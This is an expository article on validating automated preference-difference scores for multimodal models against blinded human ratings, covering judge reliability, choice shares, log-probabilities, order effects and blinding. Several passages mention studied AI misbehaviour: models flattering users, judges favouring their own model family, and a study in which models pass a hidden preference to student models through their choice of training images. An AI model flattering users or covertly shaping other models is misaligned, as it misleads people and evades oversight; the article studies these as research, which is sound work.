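# Validating automated preference-difference scores for multimodal models against blinded human ratings

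## What a preference-difference score is and what validating it means

A preference-difference score measures how much a chosen quality of an AI model's output changes when a researcher changes one thing about the input, the instructions or the model itself. Researchers use such scores to study multimodal models, which take images, audio or video as well as text. They run two versions of the same task, have a program score both outputs, and subtract one score from the other. Validating the score means checking whether human raters see the same difference when they don't know which version produced which output.

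The two versions are the conditions, A and B. A single case that runs under both, such as one image or one question, is an item. If s(A) and s(B) are the automated scores of the two outputs for an item, the preference-difference score is

D = s(A) − s(B)

and a study usually reports the average of D over all its items. The human difference is the same subtraction with human ratings in place of s. Where raters compare the two outputs side by side, it is the direction and strength of their choice. The word "preference" commits a study to very little. It refers to a gap in scores, and whether anything like favouritism lies behind the gap is a further question.

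The scoring program can be simple. In *Seeing Is Not Deciding*, Dai, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave models acting as chief executives the same business problem with and without charts. They scored each answer between 0 and 1 by fixed rules, such as whether a budget met its numerical limits, and reported the score with charts minus the score without. When no rule captures the quality being measured, researchers can use an automated judge, a model prompted or trained to rate or compare outputs in place of a person. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) describe such a judge as taking an output and a criterion, sometimes with a reference answer, and returning a score, a ranking or a label.

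### An invented example

Suppose a team wants to know whether a vision-language model (a multimodal model for images and text) flatters its users. The study and its numbers are invented. The team collects 2,000 drawings and has the model comment on each one twice. The prompt describes the drawing as the user's own in condition A and as a stranger's in condition B, and nothing else changes.

An automated judge then rates the warmth of each of the 4,000 replies from 1 to 7. For a drawing of a harbour, the reply under A gets a 6 and the reply under B gets a 4, so D = 2 for that item. Over all the drawings, the average is 5.4 under A and 4.8 under B, so the team's main result is D = 0.6.

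People rate a random subset of 200 pairs, each consisting of the two replies to one drawing, on the same scale as the judge. The raters are blinded, meaning the team hides the condition, the judge's ratings and the hypothesis from them. Any conclusion about the 2,000 drawings depends on how the human ratings compare with the judge's on those 200 pairs.

### Why studies automate, and what the human ratings are for

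The usual reasons for automating the scores are cost and scale. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared the costs of human and automated judging on a task similar to the invented one, checking whether an image supports a written comment about it. Three people, each paid $12 an hour and spending a minute per comment, cost $0.60 per comment. A judge built on OpenAI's GPT-6-astra cost about $0.017 and took two seconds. At those rates, judging the 4,000 replies about drawings would take 200 hours of human work and cost $2,400, compared with $68 for the automated judge. Human ratings of the 200 pairs would cost $240. The ratio can be larger for short texts. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech in TikTok comments, reports costs of $0.083 per human label and $0.001 per model label.

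Human ratings for a single study cost $2,400, which is affordable even after adding the recruitment and training costs that Lee and colleagues left out. The case for automation is much stronger when the ratings have to be repeated. Testing ten models with five phrasings of the prompt would cost $120,000 with human raters and $3,400 with the automated judge.

Automated ratings can be too poor to be useful, however low their price. The first judge that Lee and colleagues selected had the best agreement with the human majority of five methods, but its kappa was only 0.145, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Clearer guidelines, worked examples and a newer model raised it to 0.418. Measuring either kappa required human labels.

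Human ratings are the standard for measuring warmth because warmth is something people perceive, and there is no more fundamental measure. They are not necessarily accurate, however. Chehbouni and colleagues cite a review of twenty years of human evaluation of machine-written text, which found that criteria varied between studies and were often undefined, and that raters received vague instructions. An automated judge that correlates with such ratings may be matching something nobody has specified.

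Careful raters can also disagree. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven readers compared 60 pairs of short stories, and their agreement was barely above chance (0.070 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance level). The quality checks suggested that this was due more to readers weighing the stories differently than to carelessness. A "human difference" computed from such votes averages over people who want different things from a story. It can still serve as a reference if the study also reports how much the raters disagreed.

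### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, for example if the judge rated the harbour reply again tomorrow and gave it another 6. It is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure, which here is warmth. A judge could give that reply a 6 every time because the reply is long and full of exclamation marks, and its ratings would then be highly reliable but a poor measure of warmth.

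*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) explains the distinction with height. Repeated readings from an unbiased ruler scatter around a person's true height, and the errors cancel when the readings are averaged. On dating websites, men and women both overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more. The measured height gap between men and women is therefore too large, and collecting more profiles does not correct it. This kind of error is the main danger for a preference-difference score, since an overstatement cancels out of D only if it is equal under A and B. If it is larger under A, the excess is added to D.

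*Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) defines construct validity as how far differences in scores correspond to differences in the property of interest. This definition suits preference-difference scores well because it is stated in terms of differences. The paper also argues that distinguishing validity from reliability is useful in practice, because a measure that fails on reliability may rest on a sound idea and need only better execution, while one that fails on validity may be a good measure of something else.

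Stability is the easier property to demonstrate, and it can mislead. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, compare a judge that passes only stability tests to a thermometer stuck at one reading. They tested seven judges on scientific claims, using rewordings that kept the substance and small changes that made a claim go beyond its evidence. With cut-offs set so that the judges were comparably stable, the verdict stayed the same after 94.5% of the harmless rewordings but changed after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. Overclaiming in text is quite different from warmth in comments on drawings, and judges may well do better on warmth. But a judge this stable and this insensitive would consistently report a D near zero where people saw a clear difference.

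### Four claims in one sentence

Validation studies tend to conclude that the judge agrees with human raters, which can mean at least four different things.

| Claim | What it means for the drawings | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on outputs | Replies that get high warmth ratings from the judge also get them from people | Human ratings of single replies |
| Agreement on differences | Drawings with a large D are the ones where people also find a large gap between the two replies | Human ratings of both replies to the same drawing |
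| Correct direction and size | The average of 0.6 has the right sign and is about as large as the human average | The judge's average error under A and under B, separately |
| Reflection of the construct | The gap in warmth amounts to flattery | Evidence beyond ratings of warmth |

Agreement on outputs is the most familiar of these and the least informative about D. Replies to 2,000 drawings vary for many reasons unrelated to whose drawing it was, and a judge can track that variation and still miss a small gap within each pair, or report one that isn't there. The short-story study shows how much a judge that agrees with people on single outputs can differ from them on pairs. Its judge, an ensemble of models, had a rank correlation of 0.644 with average human ratings of single stories. (Rank correlation measures how far two sets of ratings put the same things in the same order.) The researchers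 then used the judge to compare stories by models trained for step-by-step reasoning with stories by models without that training. It scored the reasoning model's story higher in 98.3% of pairs, while human readers gave that story 55.2% of their votes.

Part of that gap arises because a judge with a slight but constant preference picks the same model in every pair, while human votes split. This doesn't as easily explain the comparison of two DeepSeek models, in which the judge favoured the reasoning model in 95.0% of pairs but readers gave it 42.9% of their votes, although the readers' interval (27.4% to 57.5%) includes an even split. The most likely reason for the failure is that the researchers had checked the judge on earlier stories that differed widely in quality, whereas the new pairs did not.

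Some studies test the difference directly. *Devils in Question Relay* (2026) concerns models that describe audio and video. Annotators chose between two captions without knowing which method had produced each, and the researchers compared each choice with the sign of the difference between the captions' existing automated scores. The two agreed on 89% of audio pairs and 87% of video pairs, close to the human agreement rates of 93% and 90%. Dai and colleagues did the same for their business problems, using 250 pairs and three blinded raters for each pair. The majority choice matched the automated scorer in 76% of cases. On budget allocation, where charts had lowered the automated score, people also chose the answer written with charts only 41% of the time. This is encouraging, but all the outputs came from one model, and the paper's discussion section contains paragraphs about an unrelated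 experiment on odour descriptions, which raises doubts about how carefully it was edited.

An automated judge can agree with human raters on which output is better every time and still get the size of the difference wrong. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), an automated judge rated work that people had produced with GPT models at 3.85 on average and work produced with Claude models at 3.56, a difference of 0.29. Human raters gave 3.52 and 3.40, a difference of 0.12. The judge favored the same model family as the human raters, but its difference was more than twice as large. It rated both families higher than the humans did, and on the study's own figures this excess was 0.18 points larger for GPT, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). A study of that size cannot establish whether the judge really favors one family more than humans do, and a team needs to know that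 before reporting 0.6 as the size of a difference.

Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, found a larger distortion despite good overall accuracy. The scorer labelled unsupported claims in answers to questions about films, cities and scientists that do not exist, and reached 0.916 on F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. By its labels, one follow-up prompt appeared to raise the rate of unsupported claims on matched cases by 9.3 percentage points over a neutral prompt. Under the reference labels, the rise was 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. The reference rater was also a language model, so the result shows that two automated raters disagree, and human ratings might agree with either. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, notes that a judge can reverse the sign of a difference if its accuracy depends on the condition,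 but only rescales the difference if its accuracy is equal under both conditions.

Some of these claims can hold even when others fail. The headline D may be about right despite poor agreement on individual drawings, because the errors can cancel in the average.

A judge could reproduce human warmth ratings exactly and still leave the claim about the construct unsupported, because warmth is only a proxy for flattery. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) defines excessive praise as the praise a reply contains minus the praise the situation warrants, which depends on the quality of the work and on what one could expect of the person. Given one excessive and one acceptable reply, the paper's metric would rank them correctly 92% of the time, against 70% for a plain GPT-5.4 judge, though the metric had been fitted to other labels by the same annotators, which gave it some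 advantage. The definition matters more here than the size of that difference. In the invented study, the drawing is the same under A and B, so its quality cannot explain the gap, but the appropriate warmth may still differ. Most people speak more gently to an artist than about an absent stranger, and few would call all of that extra gentleness flattery.

A mismatch between a proxy and the construct it stands for is most harmful when it varies with the experimental condition. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a study of cooperating AI agents that was meant to count false assertions, but its judge counted any incompatible statement, including an agent's report that a teammate had made a mistake. The mismatch was correlated with the treatment, so it biased the comparison instead of only adding noise. Better judges did not help, since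 three capable models made the same error under the same scoring rule.

### The order of the checks

Each check depends on the ones before it. The computation of the score comes first, because the judge's prompt, the scale and the averaging determine what D is. The design of the blinded ratings comes next, along with the agreement among raters, which studies often report as Fleiss' kappa (agreement on categories among three or more people, corrected for chance). If people cannot agree with one another about the 200 pairs, their ratings are a poor standard for evaluating the judge. A study can then correlate the automated and human differences, estimate how much random error the subtraction has left in each, and compare the judge's average error under A with its average error under B. Correcting the score with human labels comes last, because the judge's errors must be measured before they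 can be corrected.

What the score measures is the last question to settle, because there is little point in arguing over whether a gap in warmth is flattery until the gap is well established. But the prompts, which are part of that question, should be checked first. Crayton requires that the two prompts differ only in the way the study intends. If one prompt permits a hypothetical answer and the other forbids it, the outputs answer different questions, and correcting the scores later can't fix the comparison.

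## How automated preference-difference scores are computed

In the drawing example, D comes from a judge's ratings of each reply on a scale from 1 to 7. To obtain D, a study can also count how often a model chooses one source or output over another, compare the probabilities a model assigns to a particular answer, or measure how well an image fits a text. These scores have different units, so a difference of 0.6 can be large on one and trivial on another.

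| Type of score | What the researcher computes | Value when neither side is ahead | What the size means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice share | Share of items on which the model picks A | 1/2 with two options, 1/3 with three | How often A wins, but not by how much |
| Separate ratings | Rating of A minus rating of B | 0 | Points on the scale, if all its steps are equal |
| Log-probability | Log-probability of a target answer under A minus the same under B | 0 | A ratio of probabilities, which may not change any answer |
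| Image-text similarity | Fit of image A to a text minus fit of image B | 0 | Comparable only within one scoring model |
| Learned reward | Predicted human rating of A minus that of B | 0 | Comparable only within one reward model |

### Choice shares

Choice shares suit studies in which two sources compete inside one prompt. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multi-modal LLMs*, built 2,000 items in which an image and a text passage support different answers. In one item the photo shows five people, the passage mentions four, and the question asks how many people there are. A is the image and B is the text. Every model they tested could answer from either source alone with over 95% accuracy, so misreading is an unlikely explanation for its choices. If S_vision is the share of items on which the answer matches the image, and S_text the share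 on which it matches the text, then

Vision Ratio = S_vision / (S_vision + S_text)

and 0.5 means an even split. The formula leaves out answers that are uncertain or match neither source, and the researchers also discard answers that change when the two options swap places.

These omissions can change which modality a model appears to prefer. InternVL3-14B followed the image on 45.8% of items and the text on 37.5%, and the score leaves out the remaining 16.7%. Its Vision Ratio is 55.0%, which suggests a preference for images, although the model followed the image on fewer than half of the items. The image share would be 45.8% if all the missing items had gone to the text, and 62.5% if they had all gone to the image. Omissions can also change how models rank. Qwen2.5VL-7B followed the image slightly more often than InternVL3-38B (52.2% against 51.1%) but has a lower Vision Ratio (59.6% against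 62.4%).

Yan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text-Dominance*, keep every item in the denominator. Their items add a third source, an audio clip, and their Modality Selection Rate for a source m is

MSR(m) = (number of items on which the answer matches m) / (number of all items)

With three sources, the even value is 1/3. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the image on 72% of items and the text on 7%. The paper assumes that every answer matches exactly one source and gives no rule for refusals, which would lower all the rates. By this measure, InternVL3-14B's answers in the two-source study would score 45.8% for images and 37.5% for text. Both are below the even value of 50%, so neither source would count as preferred. Readers can work out either measure if a study reports the image share, the text share and the remainder.

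Another common formula divides the gap between the two shares by their sum. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (Lee, Yoon and Kim, 2026) uses it to compare passages given to a model as plain text with passages given as a picture of text. The score is the Vision Ratio rescaled to run from −100 to 100, and an answer counts only if the model gives it all three times. Moving the text ahead of the image raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 79.4 to 84.6 but reduced the plain gap between the shares from 33.8 to 27.6 percentage points. The model followed either source less often (on roughly 33% of items, down from 43%), and dividing by this smaller total made the remaining gap look larger. The plain gap is closer to D because it is a subtraction over all items.

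An overall share also depends on the mix of questions. Qwen2.5VL-7B followed the image on 77.6% of questions about objects but only 18.0% of questions about feelings, so its average of 52.2% would change considerably with a different mix.

Zhang and colleagues compared the Vision Ratio with human labels. Three experts read explanations from four models on 100 items and marked which source each explanation relied on. The shares differed from the Vision Ratios by 2.7 percentage points on average. This supports the averages for whole models but is weaker evidence for scores on single items. The experts also labelled explanations that the researchers had specially prompted for, which may not match how the models reached their ordinary answers.

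### Separate ratings and side-by-side comparisons

The simplest form of D is s(A) − s(B), where a judge rates each output alone. The order of the outputs can't affect the ratings, and a team can add a third condition later without rating the first two again. The main weakness is a coarse scale. *VQAScore* (Lin, 2024) notes that judges often give most image-text pairs nearly the same number, such as 90 out of 100. If the warmth judge gave both replies a 6 for most drawings, D would be zero for those drawings and the average would depend on the few that remained. If the reply under B already has a 7, the reply under A can't score higher. Rule-based scorers have a similar problem, since a pass-or-fail rule about a budget limit treats a small miss the same as a large one.

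The size of D is meaningful only if the steps of the scale are equal. Increases from 3 to 4 and from 6 to 7 both add 1 to D, but people may see one as a much larger change in warmth than the other. The direction of D depends less on this assumption, at least for a single item.

A judge can instead see both outputs and pick one. This can reveal differences too small to move a rating by a whole point, but it doesn't record how large they are. Outputs that are always slightly better win every comparison, as would outputs that are far better. Judges may also favour outputs from their own model family.

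A standard formula connects choices to an underlying scale. Cherep, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Persuasion*, write the probability of choosing A over B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(U(A) − U(B)))

where U is the "utility" of an option, a number that stands for its attractiveness to the chooser. Adding the same amount to both utilities changes nothing, so U has no natural zero and only the gap matters. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Beyond that, even a large increase in the gap barely changes the share.

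One study used two-alternative choices to find out which changes to a picture make vision-language models choose it. The researchers took 100 images for each of four tasks: buying a product, choosing a house, hiring a candidate and booking a hotel. An image-editing model made each picture more appealing while keeping the main object the same. Further rounds of editing, guided by a judge model, produced an optimised version. Nine models then chose between pictures of different objects, such as the edited photo of one hotel and the original photo of another. Each pair appeared in both orders, and the researchers set aside choices that changed with the order.

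The first edit raised a picture's probability of being chosen by about 0.2 to 0.4, and two of the three optimisation methods often added another 0.1 to 0.3. The edits had an effect in the same direction in experiments with 154 people, who chose original pictures with a probability of about 0.3 and optimised ones with a probability of 0.62 to 0.68. However, some edits changed more than the presentation. They added pools to gardens and business suits to job candidates, and a preference for those is not necessarily a response to styling.

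People and models agreed much less about which optimised pictures were best. In direct comparisons of the three methods, GPT-5 Mini chose pictures from the most successful method with a probability of 0.77 and pictures from the least successful with a probability of 0.19. The corresponding probabilities for people were 0.52, 0.51 and 0.48 across the three methods, with no significant differences. The human sample was, according to the paper, too small to detect small effects, but it would probably have revealed a gap as wide as GPT-5 Mini's. Validating model choices only on original and edited pictures would have given little warning of this disagreement.

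### Log-probabilities of a target answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Adding the logarithms of the probabilities of each token in an answer gives the answer's log-probability. Researchers can compare this number between conditions without having the model write anything, and can detect shifts too small to change its answers.

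Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Image Selection Transfers Preferences in Vision–Language Models*, used such a score to test whether one model can pass a preference to another through its choice of training images. They made eight almost identical versions of each of 8,000 photographs. Models trained to prefer owls selected one version of each photo for condition A, and neutral models selected one for condition B. The researchers trained fresh "student" models on the two selections, with the same captions, and asked the students questions with eight candidate animals as answers. For each question they computed

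r = log P(owl) − log(average P of the other seven animals)

and D is the average r of the students in condition A minus the average r of those in condition B. The unit is the nat, the unit of natural logarithms. A D of 0.69 nats means that the probability of "owl", relative to the average alternative, has roughly doubled.

Each additional token multiplies a name's probability by a number below 1, so long names tend to score lower than short ones. The paper doesn't correct for length, so r = 0 is not a neutral point. Most of the length effect cancels in D, because the candidate answers are the same under both conditions.

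A difference in nats is a weak guide to what a model will write. For owls, D was nearly equal in Qwen3-VL (0.362) and Gemma 4 (0.326), but the share of owl answers rose from 28.6% to 39.1% in Qwen3-VL and only from 2.6% to 3.1% in Gemma 4. In another experiment, the target was Ronald Reagan, one of eight US presidents. Gemma 4 had the largest shift of the three models reported (0.621 nats), yet it never answered "Reagan" under either condition. Lincoln made up about 70% of its answers, and Reagan's share of the probability rose from 2.4% to 4.5%, which was too small an increase to overtake Lincoln's.

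Blinded raters who read Gemma 4's answers could not detect that shift because it did not appear in any answer. Human ratings can validate a log-probability score only when the change in probability affects the model's output. Log-probability scoring also requires access to a model's probabilities, which some companies do not provide.

### Image-text similarity and learned rewards

When the outputs are images, a study may want to know which one fits a description better. CLIPScore, as Lin explains, uses OpenAI's CLIP model to turn an image and a text into two lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. For one text t and two images,

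D = sim(image A, t) − sim(image B, t)

CLIP scores can be insensitive to word order, so "the moon is over the cow" and "the cow is over the moon" may score about the same against a given image. The scores are also less reliable for counts and relations between objects. If conditions A and B differ in those respects, D can be close to zero or have the wrong sign.

VQAScore, which Lin helped to develop, puts a question to a vision-language model instead. The score is the probability that the model answers "Yes" when asked whether the image shows the text:

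VQAScore = P("Yes" | image, "Does this figure show [text]? Please answer yes or no.")

Lin reports that the score agrees with human judgements better than CLIPScore does on several benchmarks. The formula also works with newer models. Lin takes Google DeepMind's evaluation of its Imagen 3 image generator as a sign that stronger models, such as Gemini, improve the score. But a new model can also change the scale, so a study must score both conditions with the same model version.

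Because VQAScore is a probability, its differences shrink near 0 and 1. An increase from 0.50 to 0.60 gives a D of 0.10, while an increase from 0.98 to 0.99 gives a D of 0.01, even though it halves the probability of any other answer. On a log-odds scale, log(p/(1 − p)), the first increase is 0.41 and the second is 0.70. The choice of scale can therefore change which items appear to have the largest differences, and sometimes which condition has the higher average.

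Learned reward models predict human ratings directly. Three early examples, ImageReward, PickScore and Human Preference Score, were made by further training an existing image-text model on people's ratings of generated images. As with the utilities in the choice formula, a single reward of 2.1 means little without another reward to compare it with. The rewards also reflect whatever the raters responded to. If raters liked attractive images as well as accurate ones, a higher reward under A doesn't show whether attractiveness or accuracy improved.

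### When the answer format looks like a preference

If a model chooses between two pictures and the one from condition A is always labeled "A", a habit of answering "A" would look like a preference for condition A. *Seeing Like a Shopper* (Kim, Baek and Lee, 2026) measured this kind of habit with ShelfSight, a set of computer-generated images of shop shelves. Each shelf holds 12 products labeled A to L, and the model names the letter of the product it would choose.

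A single choice of the top-left product could reflect the product, its place on the shelf or its letter. The researchers therefore moved every product through all 12 positions, and they assigned the letters in reading order, in reverse order or at random. They then fitted a model in which each option j has a total strength

V(j) = label effect + layout effect + product effect

and the probability of choosing j is e^V(j) divided by the sum of e^V over all 12 options. Moving the products separates the product effect from the layout effect, and changing the order of the letters separates the label effect from both.

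The three commercially hosted models in the study all favoured the letter A. Labelling an option A multiplied its odds of being chosen by 2.3 for Qwen3.8-Flash, 3.5 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 8.8 for GPT-6 Luna, compared with an average letter in the same position. If effects of this size carried over to a choice between two equally good pictures, the models would choose the one labelled A 70% to 90% of the time.

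The models also favoured the top shelf over the bottom one, by 0.66 to 1.18 in log-odds, compared with about 0.11 for human shoppers choosing from photographs. When the researchers turned the image upside down, Qwen3.8-Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 switched to the physical bottom shelf, which was now at the top of the picture. These two models therefore preferred the top of the image rather than the top shelf itself.

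To correct a choice, the researchers subtract the label and layout effects from the logarithm of its probability, which leaves an estimate of the product effect. They estimate the label and layout effects from other shelves of the same image type. One test used photographs of real shelves with the products painted grey, so the model had no product to prefer. Qwen3.8-Flash still chose the first letter 45.3% of the time. The correction reduced this to 13.9%, compared with the 9.0% expected from an even choice. On the unpainted photographs, the share fell from 37.3% to 10.0%.

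The correction also brought the product rankings closer to those the researchers had estimated from other images of the same products. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the rank correlation rose from 0.44 to 0.54. Those reference rankings came from the same model's choices, so the improvement shows that the corrected scores measure the model's preferences more accurately, not that they agree more closely with shoppers.

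Format affects choices most when the options are otherwise similar. In ShelfSight, when only one product met the described need, the hosted models chose it on 90% to 96% of shelves, regardless of its position or letter. A judge may therefore pass a test with obvious right answers and still depend heavily on labels when it compares two replies of similar warmth.

### Swapping the order

When there are only two options, a simpler way to remove the advantage of coming first is to ask every question twice and swap the options the second time. Let d be the log-odds of choosing A on its merits, and b the amount that coming first adds to an option's log-odds. The log-odds of choosing A are d + b when A comes first and d − b when it comes second, so their average is d. This assumes that coming first helps both options equally. Yan and colleagues instead randomised the order of the options, which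 balances the advantage over 1,000 items but leaves it in each answer.

Many studies, including Zhang and colleagues and Cherep and colleagues, set aside pairs in which the two answers conflict. This removes the order effect but can exaggerate the preference. Suppose order has no effect and a model picks A with 60% probability each time, independently. It picks A both times in 36% of pairs and B both times in 16%, and its answers conflict in the other 48%. A's share of the pairs that are kept is 36/52, or 69%. A model that always repeats its answer would not produce this distortion, but Cherep and colleagues ran their models at default settings, which usually allow some randomness. Reporting the average over both orders, together with the share of conflicting pairs, avoids the problem.

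Both the answer options and the two sources, image and text, appear in some order in a prompt. Zhang and colleagues swapped the answer options, but their sample prompts all put the image before the text. Lee and colleagues compared text with pictures of text, and found that reversing the two sources changed which one the model preferred in 8 of 13 models on one dataset and 6 of 13 on another. Most of the openly available models favoured the text when the image came first. Part of the text preference that Zhang and colleagues found in many models may therefore come from the order of the sources, although order could have a different effect with photographs than with pictures of text.

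Averaging can also hide an order effect. On the first dataset, Qwen3-Omni's normalised score was −38 with the image first and +79 with the text first. The model mostly followed whichever source came second, but the average, about 20, would be read as a mild preference for images.

### Comparing two identical conditions

Even without any real difference, D will rarely be exactly zero, because models and judges vary between runs. A team can measure this variation by comparing a condition with itself. For the drawings, it would collect two separate sets of replies under condition B, have the judge rate both, and subtract. The true difference is zero, so the result shows how large a D can arise by chance.

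The owl study included this check in its design. A second group of neutral models selected images independently of the first, and the researchers compared the students trained on the two selections. The average difference between neutral students was 0.008 nats in Qwen3-VL, compared with an owl effect of 0.362, and 0.036 in LLaVA-1.5, compared with an effect of 0.089. The researchers required an effect to be at least twice the neutral difference. Qwen2.5-VL failed this test on a second set of photographs, with an effect of 0.071 and a neutral difference of 0.111.

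According to the paper, this rule is not a significance test, since each of the three rounds supplied only one neutral difference. To get more comparisons, the researchers also trained students on randomly reselected images. The students trained on the owl-preferring models' selections scored higher in 235 of 240 comparisons. When outputs are easy to produce, as with the drawings, a team can repeat the identical-conditions check many times and see how often chance alone produces a D of 0.6.

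The check has to repeat every random step that separates A from B. Rating the same reply twice measures only the judge's variation, not the variation between replies. If the model's settings make it return the same reply every time, two harmless rewordings of the prompt are a better comparison. For side-by-side judging, a team can also enter the same reply in both positions. A judge with no position bias would pick each position half the time. The grey shelves in ShelfSight work similarly.

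A small result in the identical-conditions check doesn't mean that a large D is correct. Two sets of replies from the same condition have about the same average length and style, so the check can't detect a judge that scores longer replies as warmer. If replies under A are longer than those under B, that judge will still report a gap that people don't see.

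## Designing the blinded human rating study

Human ratings can reveal that a judge mistakenly scores longer replies as warmer, if the raters' answers do not depend on the condition, the judge's score or the result the team hopes for. Most of the work of ensuring this comes before rating begins.

### Which items people rate

In the drawing example, the 200 pairs are a random subset, so their average human difference estimates the average for all 2,000 drawings. The team samples drawings rather than single replies because it can only calculate a human difference from ratings of both replies to the same drawing. The team excludes any drawings it used to write the judge's prompt, since the judge may do better on those than on new ones.

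Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, kept all versions of each item together in this way. Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal activity while it runs. The researchers drew ten questions for each of three behaviours (hallucination, refusal and sycophancy). For each question, they took three versions of the answer from each of two text-only models: steered towards the behaviour, steered away from it, and unsteered. This gave 180 responses, and every steered response had an unsteered counterpart whose rating could be subtracted from its own.

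If the judge scored both replies equally for most drawings, most of the 200 pairs in a random sample would have a D of zero, and few would test whether people see the differences in the judge's scores. The team can include more pairs with a large D, but it then has to weight the results. Suppose D is at least 2 in either direction for 500 drawings and smaller for the other 1,500, and the team rates 100 pairs from each group. People find an average difference of 1.0 in the large-D group and 0.2 in the other. The unweighted average over the 200 pairs is 0.6, which happens to match the judge's average. Weighting the groups by size reduces the human average to 0.4.

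Selecting pairs by their D creates another problem. Some values of D are large because of random error in the judge's scores, and people will tend to find smaller gaps in those pairs even if the judge has no systematic error.

Other studies choose items for coverage. *VisionQ* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether automated judges can compare the outputs of computer vision methods. Each question shows two to four images and asks which is best on a named criterion, such as sharpness. The answer key follows the original paper's claim about which image was best. Two human raters answered 150 of the 309 questions, including every question from the three smallest categories, which made up 41% of the rated questions but only 20% of the benchmark. This is a good way to look for problems in every category, but a plain average over the rated questions gives the small categories about twice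 their weight in the benchmark.

### Hiding the condition, the score and the hypothesis

A rater who knows that a reply addresses the artist may expect warmth and read it into the text. This inflates the ratings under condition A but not condition B, which exaggerates the difference in human ratings. Hiding the condition from raters prevents this.

The best measurements of how unblinding biases ratings come from clinical trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same outcome. *Observer Bias in Randomised Clinical Trials with Binary Outcomes* (Hróbjartsson et al., 2012) pooled 21 such trials with yes-or-no outcomes and found that unblinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratio, a measure of the treatment's effect, by 36% on average (ratio of unblinded to blinded odds ratios 0.64, 95% interval 0.43 to 0.96). A companion paper (Hróbjartsson et al., 2013) pooled 16 trials that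 used measurement scales and found that unblinded assessors exaggerated the effect by 0.23 standard deviations, or 68% (interval 14% to 230%).

Moustgaard and colleagues (2020) later compared blinded trials with unblinded ones and found no average difference, although their intervals were wide. Trials differ in many ways besides blinding, so comparisons within a trial are closer to this study, where blinded and unblinded raters could score the same replies. Warmth ratings may be more or less sensitive to unblinding than clinical ones. But if unblinded raters exaggerated the difference by 68%, they would report 0.6 instead of 0.36, and an automated judge that overstated the gap would then look accurate.

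Automated judges can also be unblinded to the condition. Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, studied whether a false sentence placed beside an image changes a model's answer about the image. Their judge received the sentence and a label for it as true, false or irrelevant. When they reran the judge on 1,799 answers without this information, average accuracy was 0.8 percentage points lower. The two runs agreed on 92.5% of answers under true text and under irrelevant text, but on only 85.7% under false text.

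The small average gap of 0.8 points suggests that knowing the condition had little effect on the overall level of the scores. But a comparison between conditions depends on the gap in each one. If the whole shift came from the false-text answers, the gap there would be about 2.4 points, and larger shifts in opposite directions could also average out to 0.8. This hardly matters for the paper's largest effects, such as the drop in GPT-5.1's accuracy on images of unusual scenes from 26.3% without any text to 7.9% with false text. It could matter a great deal for a study reporting a difference of three points.

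Hiding the automated score from raters prevents anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen. *RobustMAD* (Arunan, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models that inspect factory products, showed the score to the five experts who checked its GPT-5 judge on 370 randomly chosen questions. The experts also saw the reference answer, the model's answer and the judge's explanation. They marked whether they agreed with each score, and they agreed 93.8% of the time.

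The researchers considered blind scoring but thought that assigning five related scores to each answer would be too tiring. To limit anchoring, they chose experts who had not worked on the questions and reference answers, but these experts still saw the judge's score. Someone who would have given an answer a 3 may well accept a 4 that comes with a sensible explanation. The 93.8% therefore shows that experts found the scores defensible, which is a weaker result than experts giving the same scores themselves. Blind scoring would have been more practical if the experts had been asked for only the overall score.

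Lai and Huang's human check has the same weakness. One author reviewed 719 of the judge's labels, together with the image, the question, the reference answer and the model's response, and accepted 718. Yet the judge had changed about 10% of its labels when the condition was hidden. If the original labels were 99.9% correct, nearly all of those changes would be mistakes. It seems more likely that some answers were borderline and that the auditor would have accepted either label.

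Hiding the hypothesis from raters is useful even when they cannot see the condition. A rater who knows the study is about flattery may look for it and exaggerate the gap between a warm reply and a cooler one. The rater also has a reason to use any clue about the condition to guess the expected rating.

Members of the research team cannot be blind to the study's purpose. Gao and colleagues recruited two volunteers who had no part in the experiments. The volunteers scored the responses in separately shuffled orders, without seeing the model, the steering or the automated score. On 17 responses their scores differed by at least three points on a scale from 0 to 10, and a co-author who was blind to the condition and the automated score, but not to the study's purpose, set the final score. In *WORLDJEN* (Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits, 2026), a benchmark of video generators, a co-author cast 750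 of the 2,696 human votes. This does not show that either study is biased, but repeating the analysis without the authors' ratings would be a simple check.

### When the output reveals the condition

The model may write "your drawing has lovely light" under A and "the drawing has lovely light" under B. A rater who reads both can tell which is which, even if the rating screen hides the prompts.

The team could mask the replies by editing out words that reveal the condition. For example, they could replace "your drawing" and "their drawing" with "the drawing" in all replies, using a fixed rule so that nobody edits one condition more generously than the other. This probably does little harm to the sentence about the light, but under A the model may also write "you should be proud of this". Changing that to "the artist should be proud of this" turns encouragement into a remark about someone else,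 and deleting it removes some of the warmth the study is trying to measure.

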